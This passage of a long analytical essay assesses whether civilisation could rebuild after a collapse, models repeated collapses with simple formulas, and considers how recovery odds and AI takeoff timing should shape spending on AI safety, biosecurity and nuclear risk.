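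Some leftover parts would save even more time. People took 200 to 300 years to perfect the first precise metal screw, which machine tools need to cut metal accurately. A survivor who found one in an old workshop could use it to make many more. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since repeated this. Their success shows that the work is possible, but they had modern knowledge and reliable food, so it doesn't show how quickly a struggling community could do it.

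Other materials would be harder to replace. Sulphur is the main ingredient of sulphuric acid, which factories use to make fertiliser, batteries and much else. Miners have already removed most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, but they would first have to relearn some fairly advanced chemistry. Phosphorus is a more serious concern, because much of what farmers spread on their fields washes away. Rodriguez thinks enough remains in the ground for several more centuries of farming, and bones would be enough on a small scale. Rubber trees grow only in parts of the tropics, so most survivors would have to trade for rubber or do without.

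Large amounts of concrete would survive but be hard to reuse. Sources differ on how long buildings would last. Rodriguez expects reinforced concrete to stand for hundreds of years, while the *What We Owe The Future* notes report that it starts to degrade after twenty. Both could be true, since a building can stand long after its steel begins to rust.

### Knowledge and skills

Isolated groups have sometimes lost important skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. Tasmanians gradually stopped making bone tools, and by 3,500 years ago they had none. They also gave up eating fish, which some groups had relied on heavily. On the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, people forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could not leave.

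The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains such losses by population size. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, but a few end up better. A large society has enough of these exceptional pupils to preserve or improve a skill, but a small one may have none in a given generation, and the skill slowly declines. After a collapse, knowledge would therefore be most at risk while the population was smallest.

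Surviving examples of a technology don't always help people recreate it. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries but mostly could not make good concrete until 1824. A speaker quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* similarly argues that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

Books are the main reason to expect a better outcome this time. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, of which about 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Even if almost all of these libraries burned or rotted, some survivors would probably still find books on hygiene, crop rotation and basic chemistry.

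Survivors would also have to understand the books they had. Dartnell doubts that ordinary libraries would be enough, because their books mostly explain how to do things with modern equipment and skip the simpler stages. For example, a textbook on computer chips wouldn't help someone who can't yet make glass. Many skills, including surgery and much laboratory work, are also hard to learn from any book. *The Knowledge* tries to cover the missing stages, but it is only 300 pages long and covers mathematics in a single footnote. Dartnell would like a much larger guide with different starting points, depending on how much people had lost.

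A few simple ideas could make a large difference soon after a collapse. Dartnell would first pass on the germ theory of disease, along with instructions for making a glass lens so that people could see microbes for themselves. He once made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash. Survivors who understood germs could boil water, dig latrines away from wells, make soap, and treat diarrhoea with clean water, sugar and salt.

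Better health would matter for industry because it would let the population grow faster. According to the *What We Owe The Future* notes, the world's population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and 1700. At that rate, one million survivors would take about 11,500 years to become 100 million, compared with about 460 years at 1% a year.

Survivors might also reject technology, especially if they blamed it for the disaster. Rodriguez thinks this would slow them down by a tenth at most. Rejection would prevent recovery only if every group kept refusing technology for thousands of years, even though any group that adopted it would gain better tools and weapons. A worldwide ban would also be hard to enforce without advanced technology. These seem good reasons to doubt that rejection would be permanent, but it could cause a long delay if only a few small groups remained.

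### A lasting change in climate

The case for a quick return to farming depends on the stable climate of the past 11,700 years, so a lasting change in climate could undermine this first step of recovery. The *What We Owe The Future* notes support Rodriguez's view that warming would last for a very long time. MacAskill's best guess is that temperatures would stay roughly constant for 10,000 years after emissions stopped.

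MacAskill's notes give a more optimistic picture for crops. They put the lethal limits for major crops between 40 and 50°C. With 15°C of warming, parts of the tropics would pass those limits for some of the year, but North America, Europe and China would not. The notes also cite an IPCC finding that 5°C of local warming in temperate regions would have almost no effect on yields.

These figures suggest that heat alone is unlikely to end farming everywhere. But survivors with hand tools would find it harder to adapt than modern farmers, who can irrigate their fields and buy new varieties of seed. Survivors would depend on rain and whatever seed they had saved. Droughts and floods could also ruin harvests in places where the average temperature was still suitable.

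It is unclear whether a hot climate would be as bad for early farmers as the glacial one. If people didn't farm then because the climate was cold and constantly changing, a hotter but fairly steady climate might still suit farming, at least outside the tropics. Jehn also raises the possibility that people took up farming partly because local conditions gave them a reason to. If so, survivors in a changed climate might be able to farm but find it easier to hunt, fish and herd.

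### The odds of recovery

Few people have put a number on the chance of rebuilding. One reader of *What We Owe The Future* recalled that MacAskill gave about a 90% chance of recovery without coal and 95% with it. The book's *End Notes* set out the evidence on coal in detail, but they include neither the figures nor a calculation behind them, so both figures are best read as rough personal judgements. If the figures are right, losing access to coal would double the chance of failure from 5% to 10%, but recovery would still be very likely.

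In the chapter on recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield similarly concludes, without giving a number, that a collapse with no recovery is unlikely but not impossible.

The figures MacAskill supposes are closer to Rodriguez's than they look. Rodriguez estimated how likely survivors are to rebuild before natural causes drive them extinct, and did not include a separate chance that rebuilding is impossible. Someone who accepts her 97% to 99.99%, but sees a 10% chance that climate, fuel or lost skills would permanently block industry, should put the overall chance of rebuilding between 87% and 90%. With a 30% chance of a permanent block, it would be 68% to 70%. The chance of a permanent block matters far more than whether recovery would take 500 years or 5,000, and nobody has estimated it carefully.

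There is strong evidence that survivors could return to farming and build complex states, because people have done both many times, but the evidence that they could rebuild industry is weaker. A shortage of coal would be the most obvious obstacle, but there is no shortage yet, and no other single obstacle looks impossible to overcome. If a collapse in the near future left many survivors in several regions, a chance of around 90% that they would rebuild industry seems reasonable, though 70% would also be hard to rule out.

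A collapse a century or two from now might be harder to recover from than one today. If people kept burning fossil fuels until then, survivors would face a hotter climate with less coal. Fewer people might know how to farm or repair machines by hand, and more equipment might depend on chips that nobody could replace. But recovery could also become easier if countries switched to other sources of energy, because they would leave the remaining coal in the ground and keep adding to the stock of refined metal in their cities.

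## Repeated collapse and recovery to a worse state

A society that regained today's technology would also regain the ability to destroy itself. Humanity has had that ability since it built nuclear weapons in 1945, and Carl Sagan called the period that followed the "time of perils". If civilisation collapsed now, the survivors' descendants would go through such a period again from the start. Rozendal thinks its early phase, just after people reinvented weapons of mass destruction, would be much riskier than the present. Their society might collapse again, or survive with worse politics and values than today's. So even if recovery were 90% likely, a collapse may reduce humanity's prospects by much more than 10%.

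### A model with several restarts

Nick Bostrom had already listed "recurrent collapse" as one of four long-term scenarios for humanity, as *Nick Bostrom: an introduction* describes. Sasha Cooper, who writes as Arepo on an online forum of the effective altruism community, turned the idea into a model that produces numbers. In *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, Arepo treats history as moves between seven states:

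- pre-industrial;
- industrial, but without weapons that could cause a collapse;
- the current time of perils, which began in 1945;
- a future time of perils, after a serious setback;
- multiplanetary, with at least two self-sustaining settlements so far apart that some disasters could reach only one of them;
- interstellar, with colonies around at least two stars, or lasting security gained in some other way;
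- extinct.

The last two states are final. For each of the others, the user enters the chance of moving to every other state, and the model calculates the chance of eventually becoming interstellar. Arepo assumes that almost all the value of the future depends on becoming interstellar, so a fall in that chance measures how bad a setback would be in the long run. If the chance were 50% today and 30% after a collapse, extinction would lower it by 50 percentage points and the collapse by 20, so the collapse would be 40% as bad as extinction.

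Arepo also built a fuller version with about 65 inputs. It models the time of perils year by year and lets conditions change with each restart. The table shows results for two sets of inputs from Arepo and one from David Denkenberger, who co-founded a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters.

| Inputs | Chance of success from today | Chance after a fall to pre-industrial technology | Cost of that fall, relative to extinction | Cost of a fall to early industrial technology, relative to extinction |
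|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 44% | 35% |
| Denkenberger | 62% | 45% | 27% | 9% |
| Arepo, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 17% | 2% |

Arepo's own view is closer to the pessimistic set of inputs, but Arepo describes all the inputs as guesses. The model also doesn't treat AI separately. Arepo expects advanced AI either to lead quickly to extinction or lasting security, or to become one more dangerous tool. The first two outcomes would happen at most once, so a risk that recurs every year describes them badly.

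### A simple version

A much smaller model shows what drives these results. In each attempt, civilisation reaches lasting security with chance *s*, dies out with chance *e*, or collapses with chance *c*. After a collapse it recovers with chance *r* and tries again. The chance of getting a second attempt is *cr*, the chance of getting a third is (*cr*)², and so on, so the overall chance of success is

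*s* + *s*(*cr*) + *s*(*cr*)² + … = *s* / (1 − *cr*)

If, for illustration, *s* = 0.5, *e* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4, the overall chance of success is 81% when *r* is 0.95 and 63% when *r* is 0.5. With no second chance, it would be 50%.

In this version, each attempt is as promising as the last, so a collapse does long-term harm only if people fail to recover from it. If the chance of recovery, *r*, is 0.95, a collapse is exactly 5% as bad as extinction, even though more collapses may follow. Anyone who judges the harm of a collapse only by the chance of recovery is in effect assuming that each new attempt is as promising as the last.

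The result changes if *s* falls at each restart because resources are scarcer and the dangerous period lasts longer. In the next table, also illustrative, *e* stays at 0.1 and *c* rises by as much as *s* falls.

| Change in *s* at each restart | Overall success, *r* = 0.95 | Overall success, *r* = 0.5 | Cost of a collapse relative to extinction, *r* = 0.95 | Cost of a collapse relative to extinction, *r* = 0.5 |
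|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 63% | 5% | 50% |
| Falls by a fifth | 76% | 60% | 14% | 58% |
| Halves | 64% | 56% | 45% | 73% |

The overall chance of success falls fairly slowly because most of it comes from the first attempt, which has the same chance in every row. The harm from a collapse rises much faster. Someone who is 95% sure of recovery should consider a collapse 5% as bad as extinction if later attempts are as likely to succeed as this one, but 45% as bad if the chance of success halves with each new attempt.

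### Scarcer resources and a longer dangerous period

In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025), Arepo argues that later attempts would be harder because each civilisation uses the resources that are easiest to reach. The next one has to spend more energy and labour on the same progress, so it stays in the time of perils for longer. If *p* is the yearly chance of collapse, *N* the number of years the first civilisation needs to get through, and *f* the "friction" that slows each new attempt, the chance that civilisation number *k* gets through is

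(1 − *p*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k* − 1))

The table uses 120 years for *N*, the shortest of Arepo's three estimates. The present civilisation has already survived 80 of those years. The column with no friction follows from the same formula but is not Arepo's.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Present civilisation, 40 years left | Second civilisation, no friction | Friction of 1.4 | Friction of 4 | Friction of 16 |
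|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 14% | 6% | Below 0.1% | Close to zero |

Starting again lowers the chance of success even if the second civilisation faces no added difficulties. At a risk of 0.3% a year, the chance falls from 89% to 70% only because the second civilisation has to survive all 120 years.

The effect of friction depends on the assumption, possibly wrong, that the yearly risk stays the same when progress slows down. This seems reasonable for nuclear arsenals, which are dangerous for as long as countries keep them. But if most of the danger comes from new inventions, slower progress would spread the same danger over more years. A friction of 4 that also cut the yearly risk to a quarter would leave the second civilisation's chance at 70%, as if there were no friction.

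The rate at which resources would run out is also uncertain. There is enough coal for at least one recovery, but later civilisations could not count on it. Arepo cites a rough estimate that phosphorus reserves would last 260 to 1,390 years at today's rate of use. If each civilisation used them at that rate for 100 to 200 years, they would supply between one and fourteen civilisations. Metals last longer, but people lose some each time they recycle them. If they lost 5% each time, about half the metal would be gone after 13 rounds, or 130 years if people recycled it once a decade. Arepo also expects much of today's refined metal to corrode into thinly scattered particles within about 500 years, while Dartnell expects scrap steel to stay usable for much longer.

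Later civilisations would inherit some advantages too. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested informally that leftover refined material could make progress at least as easy as it was the first time. One of Arepo's readers added that solar electricity is now cheaper than electricity from coal, so people who preserved the technology might not need coal. Arepo replies that these advantages cannot outweigh losses that compound with every restart. That may well be true by the fifth civilisation, but the second could gain more from what it inherits than it loses through depletion. After a gap of 10,000 years, forests would have regrown and excess carbon dioxide would have left the air, but most of the useful scrap would have gone.

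### Whether collapse is likely enough for repeats to matter

Vasco Grilo, whose estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war are far lower than most, objected that such collapses are too unlikely for repeated ones to matter. Grilo put the chance that the climatic effects of a nuclear war would kill half of humanity before 2050 at about 1 in 300,000. Two collapses would be far less likely than one if a single collapse is that improbable.

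Grilo even expects a full recovery after most kinds of human extinction, because another intelligent species could evolve. Grilo assumes that this would take 132 million years on average after a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that the Earth would remain habitable for a billion years. Under those assumptions, the chance that no such species appears is 0.05%. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, Grilo makes an exception for AI, because an AI that caused extinction would arguably keep control of the future permanently.

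Arepo suspects the Earth will be habitable for intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. On Grilo's other assumptions, the chance that no new intelligent species appears in time would then be 2% to 47%. Arepo adds that human intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident. A new species might also find too little usable phosphorus and uranium to get beyond the Earth, since neither would be replenished even over tens of millions of years.

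Arepo also replies that nobody should put much trust in a precise probability for an event with almost no data, so the calculators let people enter their own estimates. Arepo thinks it matters more that a collapse could do great harm even if it were very unlikely to cause extinction directly. It could leave people exposed to natural disasters for thousands of years, and then to a longer time of perils with fewer resources.

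If Grilo's figures are right, the model adds very little, because with *c* close to zero, *s* / (1 − *cr*) is nearly the same whatever *r* is, and a second civilisation would probably be as safe from collapse as the first. But even Arepo's lowest yearly risk, 0.1%, gives the present civilisation about a 4% chance of collapse over the next 40 years. So Grilo and Arepo disagree mainly about how dangerous the time of perils is, and less about what happens after several restarts.

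### Worse values and institutions

A collapse could also do lasting damage that counting restarts would miss. Denkenberger first analysed the long-term effects of nuclear war by modelling collapse and recovery explicitly, but then realised that a war could harm the long-term future in other ways, such as by making a global totalitarian government more likely or by giving later AI systems worse values. Denkenberger therefore stopped modelling recovery and began estimating how much of the future's value a catastrophe would destroy by any route. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) had raised a similar concern that a severe enough catastrophe might push civilisation onto a worse long-term path.

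*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) gives two very different sets of estimates of how much catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential. For a full-scale nuclear war, the mean estimate in a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk was 42%, while Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's authors, estimated 7%. For a disaster that cut world food production by 10%, the estimates were much further apart in relative terms, at 13% in the survey and 0.03% from Sandberg. Sandberg's figures imply that lasting damage grows much faster than immediate harm.

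The survey is weak evidence. Only a quarter of the 32 researchers replied, and two of them had helped write the paper. Even Sandberg's 7% may be more than failed recoveries alone can explain. If a nuclear war had a 20% chance of causing a collapse, and survivors had a 10% chance of failing to recover, failed recoveries would account for a loss of only 2%. The rest would have to come from extinction, later attempts being harder, or worse values and institutions.

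*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) offers a simple way to include values, which is to multiply the chance that humanity survives by how good the future would be if it does. The same method works for recovery. Suppose survivors have a 90% chance of recovering, but the recovered world would on average be only 80% as good as the future people would otherwise have had. The collapse then destroys 28% of the future's expected value, with 18 percentage points coming from the worse world and 10 from the chance that survivors never recover.

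Politics could become harsher because people would be competing to survive. Denkenberger expects that in a nuclear winter, countries would by default ban food exports and fight over what was left. If governments knew in advance how to feed everyone, they would be more likely to cooperate, and the habits and values that survived might be better. A large nuclear war would also do the most damage in North America and Europe, where many of the leading democracies are. One forum commenter argued that the world is more democratic today than it would be in most reruns of history, so a new start would probably be worse. However, Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, which are all democracies, have some of the best prospects in a nuclear winter.

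Although bad governments usually fall eventually, the damage they do might last. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the division of resources could become fixed this century and shape civilisation indefinitely. AI could be one way this happens. If a war broke out a few years before companies or governments built very powerful AI, frightened and hostile governments might build their own priorities into it. Partly for reasons like this, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction as one way to improve humanity's long-term path.

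This danger is greatest after a disaster that leaves the AI industry largely working. If a complete collapse delayed advanced AI by thousands of years, the first survivors' fears would probably have little influence on the people who eventually built it.

A collapse could also permanently change the size of the population. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, point out that population recovery depends on how many children people choose to have, which in turn depends on economic and social conditions. A rebuilt world could have today's technology but far fewer people.

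### Whether survivors would be more careful

Rozendal argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (2019) that we should expect catastrophes short of extinction to make the long-term future worse. Rozendal considers the quality of a recovered society even more uncertain than the chance of recovery, and suspects that most people assume such a society would be, on average, about as good as today's.

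Some changes might be for the better. A rebuilt society might rely less on fossil fuels, and Arepo accepts that people who knew why the last civilisation fell might develop dangerous technology more cautiously. Major disasters have had good side effects before, and the Second World War plausibly helped women gain more power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* also considers both good and bad effects, using the degree of compromise as a key measure.

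Suppose the first attempt in the simple model is as before, but greater caution gives every later one an 80% chance of success and only a 10% chance of collapse. With *r* at 0.95, the overall chance of success is 83.6% from today and 84.0% just after a collapse. In the model, the collapse would slightly improve humanity's long-term prospects, but the model leaves out the billions of people who would die in it.

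For this to happen, the lesson would have to survive until people could build such weapons again, which might take thousands of years. The Second World War began only 21 years after the First ended, when many people still remembered it.

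## How the three answers combine into priorities

The odds of recovery after a collapse, the date of an AI takeoff and the spread of risk across causes affect priorities only if they change how much good one project does compared with another.

### Survival as a product

To avoid an existential catastrophe, humanity has to get through every danger it faces. If the dangers are independent, and cause *i* has a probability *x*ᵢ of ending in existential catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is

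*S* = (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃)…

Removing one cause raises *S* by that cause's probability multiplied by the chance of getting through all the others. Removing a 3% risk therefore adds 2.7 percentage points if the only other risk is 10%, but only 0.3 points if it is 90%, because the other catastrophe would probably happen anyway.

As an illustration, suppose the next century brings a 10% chance of an AI takeover, a 3% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, and a 5% chance of a nuclear war that causes a collapse. If *n* is the chance that humanity never recovers from the collapse, then

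*S* = 0.90 × 0.97 × (1 − 0.05*n*)

The table shows how many percentage points different projects would add to *S*.

| Project | Gain if *n* is 5% | Gain if *n* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the AI risk | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Halve the pandemic risk | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Halve the chance of a nuclear collapse | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The odds of recovery change the value of preventing a nuclear collapse tenfold, but hardly affect the other two projects. Halving *n* would do as much good as halving the chance of collapse, and better preparation for recovery might also help after collapses with other causes.

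The first column may not apply to someone who is 95% sure of recovery. If each restart halves the chance of success, as in one version of the restart model, the right figure for *n* would be 45%, which raises the gain from 0.11 points to almost 1.

The formula assumes that the dangers are independent, but this has little effect on *S* when the risks are this small. With *n* at 5%, *S* is 87.1%. It would be 86.8% if no two of the catastrophes could happen in the same future, and 90% if the smaller ones happened only in futures where AI would have taken over anyway. In that last case, however, preventing the pandemic would not raise *S*.

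### Dividing a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how best to divide a fixed budget when the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. For each risk, they divide the chance of surviving it by its "addressability", which is how much each dollar raises that chance. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the money should go to both risks.

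The rule can give surprising answers. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the overall chance of survival would be 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

In their first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, but spread the money too evenly and underweighted how likely each disaster was. *People do not allocate enough resources to risks*, a forum discussion of the work, quotes the researchers' suggestion that decision-makers should compare complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk.

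A reader in that discussion objected that in one of the paper's examples, humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all the dangers. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when every survival chance is above 90%, and noted that Ord makes a similar point in an appendix to *The precipice*. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first chance is worth only 10% more than an equal increase in the second.

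*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* points out that the cause whose risk someone can cut the most may not be the one where they reduce total risk the most. In the example above, this effect is modest but enough to decide a close choice, since cutting the AI risk by 1 percentage point is slightly better than cutting the pandemic risk by 1.05 points. The effect is much larger for someone who puts the AI risk at 50%, because each point off the AI risk is worth nearly twice as much as a point off a small risk.

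### What an early takeoff changes

If the yearly risk is steady, a 5% chance of a nuclear collapse per century is about 0.1% over 2 years and 1.5% over 30. An early takeoff would therefore leave little time for such a collapse to happen first. This matters a great deal if the takeoff then determines what becomes of the other dangers.

The next table assumes that it does. It keeps the AI risk at 10% whenever the takeoff comes, treats the pandemic risk as steady too, and sets *n* at 50%. The gains are again in percentage points.

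| Project | Takeoff in 2 years | Takeoff in 30 years | Other dangers last all century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the AI risk | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Halve the pandemic risk | 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Halve the chance of a nuclear collapse | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

A takeoff in two years would make work on pandemics and nuclear war nearly 50 times less valuable than if those dangers lasted all century. But this depends heavily on the takeoff leaving no later risk from either. If there is a 10% chance that humanity comes through the takeoff with nuclear war as likely as before, the chance of a nuclear collapse this century is about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% for the first two years.

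The yearly risk might also rise as the takeoff approaches. In a 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. If the yearly risk from pandemics were ten times higher just before a takeoff, two such years would carry as much risk as twenty ordinary ones.

Rozendal's claim that timing usually changes other risks only modestly applies to cases like a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe, which leaves 90% of the later risk in place. It doesn't apply to a takeoff that always settled the other dangers, because none of the later risk would remain. Rozendal makes this distinction too, writing that anyone nearly certain of superintelligence before 2100 should heavily discount existential risk after that date.

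An earlier catastrophe can still account for much more of the total risk than a later one if it is likely enough, as in the example of a 90% pandemic risk followed by a 90% AI risk. But each danger's share of the risk is then a poor guide to what to work on. Removing either danger would lower the total from 99% to 90% and so be equally valuable, even though the pandemic seems to account for ten times as much of the risk.

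The product also shows how much a delay to the takeoff would have to lower the AI risk. Moving the takeoff from 2 years away to 30 adds 28 years in which a pandemic or nuclear war could happen first. With *n* at 50%, the delay raises the overall chance of survival only if it lowers the AI risk from 10% to below about 8.6%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a survey in which experts put the risk from human-level AI at 18% on average. If the risk starts at 18%, the delay would have to lower it to below 16.7%. Twenty-eight years of safety research could plausibly achieve either reduction, but a delay without safety work might not.

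### Why the largest risk may not deserve the next dollar

A large risk is a reason to work on a cause, but a donor also needs to know how much an extra dollar would reduce that risk. That depends on how tractable the problem is and how much other people already spend on it. Donors usually fund the best opportunities first, so returns tend to fall as a field grows.

*A critique of The Precipice* discusses Ord's Principle of Proportionality, which applies if all risks are equally tractable or if nobody knows which are more tractable. Under this principle, the world should divide its resources among causes in proportion to each one's share of the total risk. Individuals should then give their money or time to the causes that receive less than their share.

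The critics object that Ord does not justify the rule and that its original source offers only a conjecture. But it follows from a simple assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of spending on a cause removes the same fraction of its risk. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

*x* / *m*

where *x* is the cause's risk and *m* is the money already going to it. The next dollar does equal good everywhere when *m* is proportional to *x*. This assumption is reasonable for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. It would be wrong for a problem that needs one large investment, such as a factory, before it makes any progress.

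The critics' other, stronger objection is that Ord's book estimates the size of each risk but hardly estimates tractability. They suspect that AI is less tractable than engineered pandemics, because researchers do not understand exactly how an AI catastrophe would unfold, while most of the remaining problems in biosecurity are about engineering and policy.

In the illustrative case, cutting the AI risk by a given fraction does 3.6 times as much good as cutting the pandemic risk by the same fraction. Pandemic work would therefore be the better choice if the same money could cut the pandemic risk by a fraction more than 3.6 times as large as the cut it could make in the AI risk. For work on nuclear collapse, the fraction would have to be more than 44 times as large if *n* is 5%, and more than 4.3 times as large if *n* is 50%.

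AI safety may have become more tractable since the critics wrote. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety easier to study through experiments, and that the field mainly lacked money and skilled people rather than useful ideas. This is the judgement of an organisation that funds such work, and it shows only that there is more to study, not that the research will prevent a takeover.

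Neglect could also be a reason to prioritise preparing for recovery. 80,000 Hours notes that measures to help civilisation survive or rebuild get very little attention, but it recommends the field only "sometimes", because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top causes. A donor who finds a good project in a neglected field can achieve a lot with a small donation, even if the field can't employ many people.

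### When to do which kind of work

In a 2014 essay, Ord considered how the value of work on existential risk depends on when people do it. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, meaning that people see what needs doing more clearly when they are closer to the danger. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may find that developers built a different kind, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

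Ord gives four reasons to start some kinds of work early:

- A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, so research into priorities should come early.
- Training and better organisation improve all the work that follows.
- Recruiting people or raising money can multiply the resources available later.
- Some research has to go through many stages in order, and extra staff cannot make up for a late start.

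At the time, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the best-known AI researchers among them gave 2050. Ord therefore expected 25 to 35 years before most of the AI risk arrived, and recommended spending a decade on setting priorities, training and recruiting before focusing more on specific research. Research on a specific danger in 2014 might have had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while recruiting or improving priorities might have had ten times as much.

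A nearer takeoff weakens the case for growth. If an hour spent on recruiting leads to labour that grows by 20% a year, it becomes about 95 hours after 25 years but only 1.7 hours after three. Nearsightedness also matters less, since researchers can already test systems similar to those they are worried about.

Early growth in AI safety seems to have been worthwhile. Coefficient Giving's letter describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is one of the funder's best examples, so it shows what growth can achieve but not what a typical grant achieves.

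Ord later added a reason to do some direct research early, as a hedge. If the takeoff comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each extra person makes a larger difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early takeoff and an 80% chance of a late one, and ten times as much work will have gone into safety before the late one. Under the earlier assumption about doublings, an hour of work that helps only with an early takeoff is worth 2.5 times as much as an hour that helps only with a late one.

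In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He considers whether to write a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. With a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance of an early takeoff.

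If *p* is the chance of a takeoff before a project pays off, the project has to be 1 / (1 − *p*) times as good as one that pays off immediately. That is 1.25 times as good if *p* is 20%, and five times as good if *p* is 80%. Ord wrote in March 2026, before METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Readers who now expect a takeoff much sooner because of that report have less reason to start a five-year project, but those who still consider a wide range of dates plausible may not need to change their plans.

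A wide range of possible takeoff dates also supports a mix of projects. Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early takeoff, while people who specialise in AI risk may undervalue work that takes five years or more. The same applies to other causes. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that the risk from asteroids is spread fairly evenly over time, while climate change is likely to do most of its harm later. If climate change did cause a disaster in the next decade, it would more likely be through unexpected feedback than gradual warming, so preparing for that decade would require different work.

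### How funders and advisers divided their efforts

Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in this area, greatly increased its spending on AI safety and biosecurity, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
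| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In March, the funder's chief executive had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

The funder gives two main reasons for the urgency. Many experts, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well. One of its teams plans for a takeoff within a few years, while its other AI teams divide their efforts across a range of possible dates. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* had already argued, using a model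 of when donors should spend, that they should probably increase their spending immediately.

The funder's spending on biosecurity and AI safety grew at similar rates. It spent 5.6 times as much on AI as on biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. The right ratio depends on whose risk estimates are correct. If the 2025 figures were the world's entire spending, then by the *x* / *m* rule the next dollar would do 1.8 times as much good in biosecurity as in AI according to Ord's estimates or the tournament experts'. According to the superforecasters' estimates, it would do seven times as much good in AI, because they consider extinction from engineered pathogens so unlikely. A proper calculation would include spending by governments, companies and other donors, which could easily change the result that favors biosecurity.

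Coefficient Giving does not follow such a formula. Its chief executive explains that it has tried to make the last dollar it spends equally valuable within causes and sometimes across them, since otherwise it could do more good by moving money. As its budget grows, it is paying less attention to this comparison and more to creating new organisations. Many of its best grants were far better than its minimum standard, but they only became possible once someone had found a founder.

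The careers adviser 80,000 Hours has narrowed its work much further. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still researched careers in many other causes until 2025. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the group would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. Existing advice would stay online, and the job board would still list other jobs, but more selectively. The group would still cover biosecurity where AI affects it.

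80,000 Hours thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence AI before laws and norms became fixed. It called its shift in focus to AGI a bet and acknowledged that this would leave other causes more neglected, but suggested that someone else could offer careers advice on biosecurity or nuclear security. By early 2026 it considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but kept the strategy.

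Nuclear risk has attracted less new money. Longview, which advises donors, directed over $50 million across all its areas in 2025. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that it also helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive philanthropy on nuclear weapons. The $10 million is less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI in 2025, although the two amounts cover different periods and organisations.

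80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both seem to have responded to an earlier expected takeoff more by changing the scale of their effort than by reordering their causes. Neither organisation's announcement mentions the odds of recovery.

### Which answer would change the ranking most

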